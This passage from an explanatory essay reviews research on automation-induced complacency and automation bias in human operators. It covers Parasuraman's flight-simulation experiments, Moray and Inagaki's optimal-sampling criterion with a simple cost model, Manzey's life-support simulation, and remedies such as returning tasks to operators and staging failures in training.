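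At a detection rate of 80 per cent, people with variable automation would catch an average of 3.6 faults, in addition to the 11.5 that the automation catches. The total of 15.1 is higher than the 14.6 for the constant, highly reliable automation, even though the variable automation is less reliable on average. In the experiment, too, the person and the computer together did better when reliability varied.

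However, no sensible manufacturer would make a good monitor unreliable for part of the day to keep the crew alert. If the automation caught 15,999 of 16,000 faults, the most attentive crew could catch only one more, while an hour of deliberately poor performance would make the automation miss far more than one. Steady performance makes failures harder for operators to catch, so designers need other ways to keep them checking.

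### A questionnaire about complacency

The laboratory also developed a questionnaire, the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published in 1993. Respondents rate how far they agree with statements about everyday automatic devices. The statements cover confidence in the devices, reliance on them, trust in them and views of their safety.

The scale measures only the "potential" for complacency, meaning attitudes that might make someone complacent, and not whether that person checks a machine. A person can agree strongly that cash machines are reliable and still count her money. In the second experiment, people with only one task monitored well, although some of them presumably had favourable opinions of automation. A high score may therefore matter only when the person is busy.

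### How often an operator should look

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missed failures do not prove complacency, since even an operator who divides her attention perfectly will miss some events. They argued that researchers should call an operator complacent only if she looks at the automation less often than an optimal observer would.

The 1993 experiment, in which each fault lasted ten seconds, illustrates the difficulty. An operator who glances at the meters at regular intervals and always recognises a fault when she sees one will catch every fault if she looks every 10 seconds, and half of them if she looks every 20. A detection rate of 75 per cent corresponds to a look about every 13 seconds, and 32 per cent to one about every 31 seconds. Whether 31 seconds is too long depends on how looking more often would have affected her performance on the tracking and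 fuel tasks.

A simple model shows how reliability enters into this. The model is only an illustration, and much cruder than any real workplace. Let each look cost K, because it takes the operator away from other work. Failures occur at a rate of r per hour, and each costs C for every hour that it remains undetected. If she looks every T hours, a failure will last T/2 hours on average before she finds it. Her expected cost per hour is then

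K/T + rCT/2.

The first term falls as she looks less often, and the second rises. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives the interval with the lowest total cost:

T = √(2K/(rC)).

With K = 1 and C = 200, the best interval is 1 hour for a machine that fails once in 100 hours (a rate of 0.01 per hour) and 10 hours for one that fails once in 10,000 hours (0.0001 per hour). A machine that is a hundred times more reliable therefore needs a tenth as many looks. The next table gives the cost per hour of each interval for each machine.

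| Failure rate | A look every hour | A look every 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per hour | 2.00 | 10.10 |
| 0.0001 per hour | 1.01 | 0.20 |

An operator who checks the second machine every 10 hours is checking as often as she should, but she would be complacent if she checked the first machine that rarely. If she checks the second machine every hour, she spends five times as much as she needs to. In 2003, Moray called checking too often "scepticism" and checking as often as one should "eutactic".

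When the more reliable machine fails, the operator takes five hours on average to find the failure. A crew could follow the best available policy for checking the machine and still, on rare days, have an accident. An investigator who learned that they had not looked at the machine for hours might well call them complacent.

The formula also requires the operator to know how often the machine fails. She can hardly learn this from experience if it fails once in 10,000 hours, which is about five years of full-time work. If she believes that a machine with a failure rate of 0.01 has a rate of 0.0001, she will look every 10 hours, which would be optimal if she were right but is far from optimal for the actual machine. Whether she is complacent then depends on whether she had good reason for her belief, so Moray and Inagaki's criterion does not entirely remove the need for the "unjustified assumption"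 in NASA's old definition.

Singh and colleagues define automation-induced complacency as the inability to detect an automation malfunction. This definition is weak because it considers only the result. Someone who misses a fault because she is putting out a fire would count as complacent.

### Did the participants look too seldom?

Parasuraman and colleagues measured detection, so they could not say directly how often participants looked at the meters. Their instructions also make the poor results easier to excuse, because participants who neglected the meters to focus on tracking and fuel were doing as they had been told. The researchers also warned participants about the automation's failures, but did not say how many missed faults would outweigh a badly placed target.

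The best reply to Moray and Inagaki is that the results for the other tasks are evidence of complacency even by the stricter definition. People with variable automation caught far more failures than people with constant automation, yet the groups did not differ significantly in tracking or fuel management. If catching more failures did not worsen performance on the other tasks, people with constant automation could have caught more too, and an optimal observer would have done so.

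The strength of the evidence that the extra looks caused no loss depends on whether the experiment could have detected one. In the experiment on temporary automation, Parasuraman and colleagues found that individuals differed so greatly in managing the fuel that even an apparent benefit of automation did not reach significance. A small loss could easily have gone undetected for the same reason. The extra looks may have caused no loss or only a small one, and they could still have been worthwhile if the loss was small.

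*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a cost to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and compares participants' strategies with the best one. In the model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is.

This seems to contradict the square-root formula, in which a more reliable machine needs fewer looks. One possible reason is that faults in this kind of task disappear whether or not the operator notices them. When each lasts ten seconds, a look can reveal only faults that began in the previous ten seconds. A look has about a 1 in 30 chance of finding a fault if the automation misses two in ten minutes, and about a 1 in 9 chance if it misses seven. An operator for whom catching a fault is worth the effort of 50 looks should therefore look every ten seconds in both cases.

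When the researchers applied their model to results from an earlier experiment, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had less efficient monitoring strategies, but that these strategies became more efficient over time. The researchers considered this inconsistent with complacency, presumably because people who were growing complacent should have become worse at monitoring as they got used to the machine.

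That conclusion holds only if complacency has to grow over time. Suppose a participant's strategy costs twice as much as the best one at first and one and a half times as much at the end. She has improved, but if the remaining excess cost comes from checking too rarely, she is still complacent by Moray and Inagaki's definition. Langer's theory also allows for this, since people can form a fixed opinion at first exposure and be complacent from the start. The improvement counts most strongly against the idea that trust builds slowly and checking declines as it does.

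### Experiments with a standard for checking

Researchers can also meet the objection by designing a task in which everyone can agree on what the operator should have checked. Dietrich Manzey, a psychologist at the Berlin Institute of Technology, and his colleagues did this with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes the task and reviews the earlier experiments that used it.

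The system keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits. Nine things can go wrong with it, such as a blocked valve or a faulty sensor. An automated aid announces and diagnoses the fault, and the operator has to order the right repair. The operator also has other tasks, such as recording the carbon dioxide level every minute.

Most of the readings the operator needs to check the diagnosis are hidden. She has to click on a tank, flow meter or graph to see its values, which then stay visible for ten seconds. Each malfunction has its own symptoms, and two to four particular readings are enough to confirm most diagnoses, so the researchers can compare the readings she opened with the ones she needed. If she needed three and opened only one, her checking was incomplete, even if the aid was right.

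In two studies published in 2008, Bahner and colleagues had the aid give a wrong diagnosis, which 21 per cent of participants followed in one study and 75 per cent in the other. Those who followed it had tended to accept the aid's diagnoses without proper checks. Only a minority of participants made the error after looking at all the information they needed. This is much better evidence of complacency than a missed fault alone, because it connects the error with a habit that the researchers had recorded separately.

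However, this standard is logical, and Moray and Inagaki had asked for an optimal one. An operator can be sure of a diagnosis only by opening all the necessary readings, but being sure may not be worth the effort. A repair takes 60 seconds in this simulation. If a full check took 10 seconds, a wrong diagnosis wasted one repair, and nothing else were at stake, checking would save time only if the aid were wrong more than once in six times. An operator whose aid was wrong once in 20 times would spend 10 seconds on each check to save an average of 3. In a real capsule, a wrong repair might deprive the crew of oxygen, so checking would be worthwhile even if the aid almost never failed. The researchers' standard suits that situation better than it suits the experiment, in which students could lose only points.

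Manzey and colleagues used the same simulation to test whether people check less when an aid does more of the work. They recruited 56 engineering students. Some worked without an aid, and the others used one of three aids. The first gave only a diagnosis, the second also listed the actions to take, and the third carried out the whole repair once the student had approved it. All three aids improved performance and reduced workload. Complacency effects appeared with all three and did not depend on how much the aid did. However, students who had used the most automated aid had difficulty when they had to work by hand again.

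Other experiments had produced conflicting results. In a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, pilots dealt with ice on the wings or the tail, and wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended an action than when it only identified the problem. Pilots followed the advice even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that it was wrong. Lorenz and colleagues found the opposite tendency in 2002. Their participants spent more time checking an aid that would act by itself unless they vetoed it, perhaps because the veto's fixed time limit gave them a definite period for checking and a clear reason to use it.

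### Complacency as a question of attention

By 2010 Parasuraman had come to explain complacency mainly by how people divide their attention. He and Manzey reviewed the evidence in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation (2010)* and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, as in the 1993 experiments. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it.

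Parasuraman and Manzey connected complacency with automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of examining the evidence oneself. Researchers had usually studied the two separately, complacency in people who monitor a process and automation bias in people who receive recommendations. In both, the operator does not look at the information that would reveal the machine's mistake. For example, an operator in the life-support task accepts the diagnosis without opening the readings, and one in the flight simulation does not check the meters because the automation is monitoring them.

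This account makes complacency much less of a moral failing. An operator with three tasks has to neglect something at any moment, and it is reasonable to neglect the automated one. The account also explains why the same people monitor well when they have nothing else to do. It does not specify how much attention would be enough, so it supplements Moray and Inagaki's criterion without replacing it. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, complacency results from the way the person, the situation and the machine affect one another over time.

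A second experiment by Manzey and colleagues suggests that inattention is only one of several reasons people follow an aid's wrong diagnosis. Some do not open all the readings. Others open them, see that they contradict the aid, and believe the aid anyway. They judged the aid more trustworthy than the readings, so looking more carefully would not have changed their decision.

There were also signs that people can open the right readings without taking in what they show, an effect the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing". This is a problem for definitions of complacency based on how often an operator looks. Suppose an operator opens the oxygen graph on schedule and it shows a leak, but the aid reports a faulty sensor and she orders a new one. A record of her clicks would show that she checked as often as she should, even though she missed the leak, perhaps because she expected the graph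 to agree with the aid. To identify this kind of error, researchers have to find out what she remembers of the graph as well as whether she opened it.

### Returning the task to the operator

If people monitor a task badly because a machine has been doing it for a long time, one remedy is to return the task to them occasionally. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this with the same flight simulation in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. Morrison had published an early account of the work in 1993.

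Eighteen non-pilots supervised the automated engine task for three half-hour sessions while they tracked the target and managed the fuel. One group had the automation throughout. A second group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session and then returned it to the computer. In a third group, only people who had been catching fewer than 57 per cent of the automation's failures had to take over.

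In the first 40 minutes, all the groups detected only about 35 per cent of the failures. After the ten minutes of manual control, the second and third groups detected an average of about 62 per cent. In the first ten minutes with the automation back on, they caught about 60 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent in the group that never took over. Scheduling the manual control worked as well as basing it on a test of individual performance, probably in part because most people would have failed the test. Experienced pilots also benefited.

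The improvement faded during the rest of the experiment, so in a further study another group took over twice, once in the second session and once in the third. Their detection rate stayed higher. The researchers concluded that having people take over repeatedly could maintain good monitoring over long periods, and that they would need to do so more often if the required standard were higher.

It is less clear why taking over helps. Kessel and Wickens had found that practice by hand teaches people how a system normally behaves, but everyone in these experiments had already practised. Ten minutes of manual control may instead remind people that the meters need watching. An operator who handles every fault herself sees many more of them than when the automation handles most, and she may conclude that faults are common.

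The remedy also has a drawback, because people are not especially good at the task by hand. If automation catches 14 of the 16 faults that occur every ten minutes, an operator who catches 35 per cent of the rest will miss 1.3. After a period of manual control, she catches 62 per cent of the rest and misses about 0.8. But if she catches 75 per cent of faults by hand, she misses 4 during ten minutes of manual control, which is 2.7 more than usual. She then misses about half a fault fewer every ten minutes, so she needs about 50 minutes to make up the difference, and by then much of the improvement may have gone. If the automation catches only 9 faults in 16, manual control reduces misses immediately, because she would otherwise miss between 4 and 5.

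An airline could avoid most of this problem by leaving the automation running in the background during the manual period to catch what the pilot missed. It could also choose a quiet part of the flight. Switching often between manual and automated control is probably a bad idea, though. In another experiment in the collection, people could hand the tracking task to perfectly reliable automation for two minutes at a time. They did so between 3 and 10 times in 20 minutes, and preliminary results suggested that performance on all three tasks fell as the number of switches rose. Overall, performance seemed to suffer less when people controlled the switches themselves than when the computer did.

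### Letting trainees see the automation fail

An easier remedy is to let people see the machine fail before they have to depend on it. In experiments by Bahner and colleagues, participants who had never seen the aid fail, for example during training, were more likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly. Manzey and colleagues later found that seeing the aid fail had stronger effects than seeing it work. A single wrong diagnosis in training may therefore influence a trainee more than a long run of correct ones.

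Telling people about failures seems to be much less effective. In their first experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues warned everyone that the automation was not completely reliable, yet people using automation with constant reliability still missed most of the failures it did not detect. The 2010 review likewise concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The life-support experiments seem to support a less pessimistic conclusion, but the two are compatible if seeing a failure makes people check more, but not everything.

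Operators learn from automation failures only if they notice them. In the first experiment, participants whose automation had constant low reliability had 70 failures to find, which should have been enough experience. But they missed most of them, and each missed failure disappeared by itself after ten seconds, so a participant could finish the session believing that the automation had done rather well. An instructor can prevent this by stopping the simulation after a missed failure and showing the trainee the reading she should have opened.

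It is harder to decide how often to stage a failure, because a trainee who meets one in every session may conclude that the machine often breaks down. By the square-root formula, if she believes failures are a hundred times more common than they are, she will check the machine ten times as often as she should. With the more reliable machine in the earlier example, she would check every hour instead of every ten hours, at a cost of 1.01 per hour instead of 0.20. An instructor can reduce this risk by telling trainees how rare failures are in service and explaining that the simulator produces them far more often so that everyone will have seen one.
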